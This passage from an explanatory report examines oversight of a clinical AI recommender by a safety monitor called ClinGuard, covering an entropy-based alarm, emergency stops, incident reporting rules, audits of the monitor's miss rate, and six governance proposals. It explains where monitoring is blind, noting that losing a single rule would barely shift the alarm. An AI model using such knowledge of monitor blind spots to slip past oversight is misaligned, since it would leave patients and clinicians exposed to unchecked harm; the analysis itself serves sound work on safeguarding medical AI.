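ClinGuard's alarm for near-total agreement measures how varied the monitor's verdicts are, which Wu and colleagues call "consensus entropy". For a monitor that approves a share *a* of recommendations and blocks the rest, the usual formula for entropy is:

H = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

H is 0 if the monitor approves everything and 1 if it approves half. The illustrative monitor from earlier sections approves 86.5% of recommendations, so H is 0.57. If it stopped catching harmful advice but still raised its usual false alarms, it would approve 90.5% and H would fall to 0.45, a drop that a hospital with enough cases could notice.

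Losing a single rule, such as one on spironolactone, is much harder to detect. If that rule had blocked one recommendation in 1,000, H would fall by less than 0.01.

### Stopping the system and reporting incidents

ClinGuard's emergency stop took about 0.13 milliseconds in the bench test. In a hospital, the delay would come from people, who have to notice a problem, believe it and find someone with permission to act. The hospital also has to decide what happens to the recommender when the monitor stops. If recommendations keep reaching physicians unchecked, the stop could make care more dangerous. Sending every recommendation for full human review is safer, but the hospital needs enough staff to do it.

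In Utah's pilots of AI that diagnoses and treats a narrow set of conditions, such as mild acne, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The report pauses autonomous treatment, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This rule depends on someone connecting the injury to the AI system, which would be difficult in the running case without the emergency potassium result.

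The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI encourage hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to independent bodies, so that hospitals can learn from each other's mistakes. US law protects many such reports from use in lawsuits, which encourages candour but means the patient's family may never see them. The hospital should therefore also keep the underlying facts in the patient's record and the monitor's log.

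### Auditing approvals and blocks

To calculate the monitor's miss rate, a hospital needs to know how much harmful advice it blocked as well as how much it approved. In the illustration, suppose clinicians review all 135 blocked recommendations and find 40 harmful ones. They also review a random sample of 260 of the 865 approved recommendations and find 3 harmful ones, which suggests about 10 among all 865. The monitor therefore missed an estimated 10 of 50 harmful recommendations, a miss rate of 20%.

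With only 3 harmful approvals in the sample, the true miss rate could be from about 5% to 42%. Reviewing the 260 approvals at five minutes each would take nearly 22 hours. The hospital could narrow the range by combining several months of audits, or by testing the monitor on invented patients with prescriptions known to be dangerous. In the running case, a test with trimethoprim and spironolactone would have revealed the gap in a few minutes.

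### Six proposals from March 2026

Bisson and colleagues propose six interventions for medical AI agents: an auditable ethics module, clear conditions for human override, structured profiles of patients' preferences, better tools for hospital ethics committees, an open international collection of ethical test cases, and supervised trials in real clinics. They also want regulators to approve the ethics module itself, which would extend oversight to many ethics-only monitors that are now largely unregulated.

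Some of these measures would have done little for this patient. She had no unusual preferences to record in a profile. A rule requiring human review of high-risk treatment might not have applied to a common antibiotic, and a physician was already signing off. The shared test cases could have helped a hospital compare ethics monitors before buying one, if they included dangerous prescriptions as breaches of the duty to avoid harm. Bisson and colleagues also recognize that the records may overwhelm the committees reading them, and recommend templates and training to reduce the work.

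They offer no outcome data for the six interventions, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that ClinGuard improves safety. In Duke's planned trial of ClinGuard, the primary outcomes are how long it takes to place patients in nursing homes and how often staff have to redo work. Near misses and the errors that ClinGuard stops are secondary outcomes, so the trial could succeed without showing that patients were safer.
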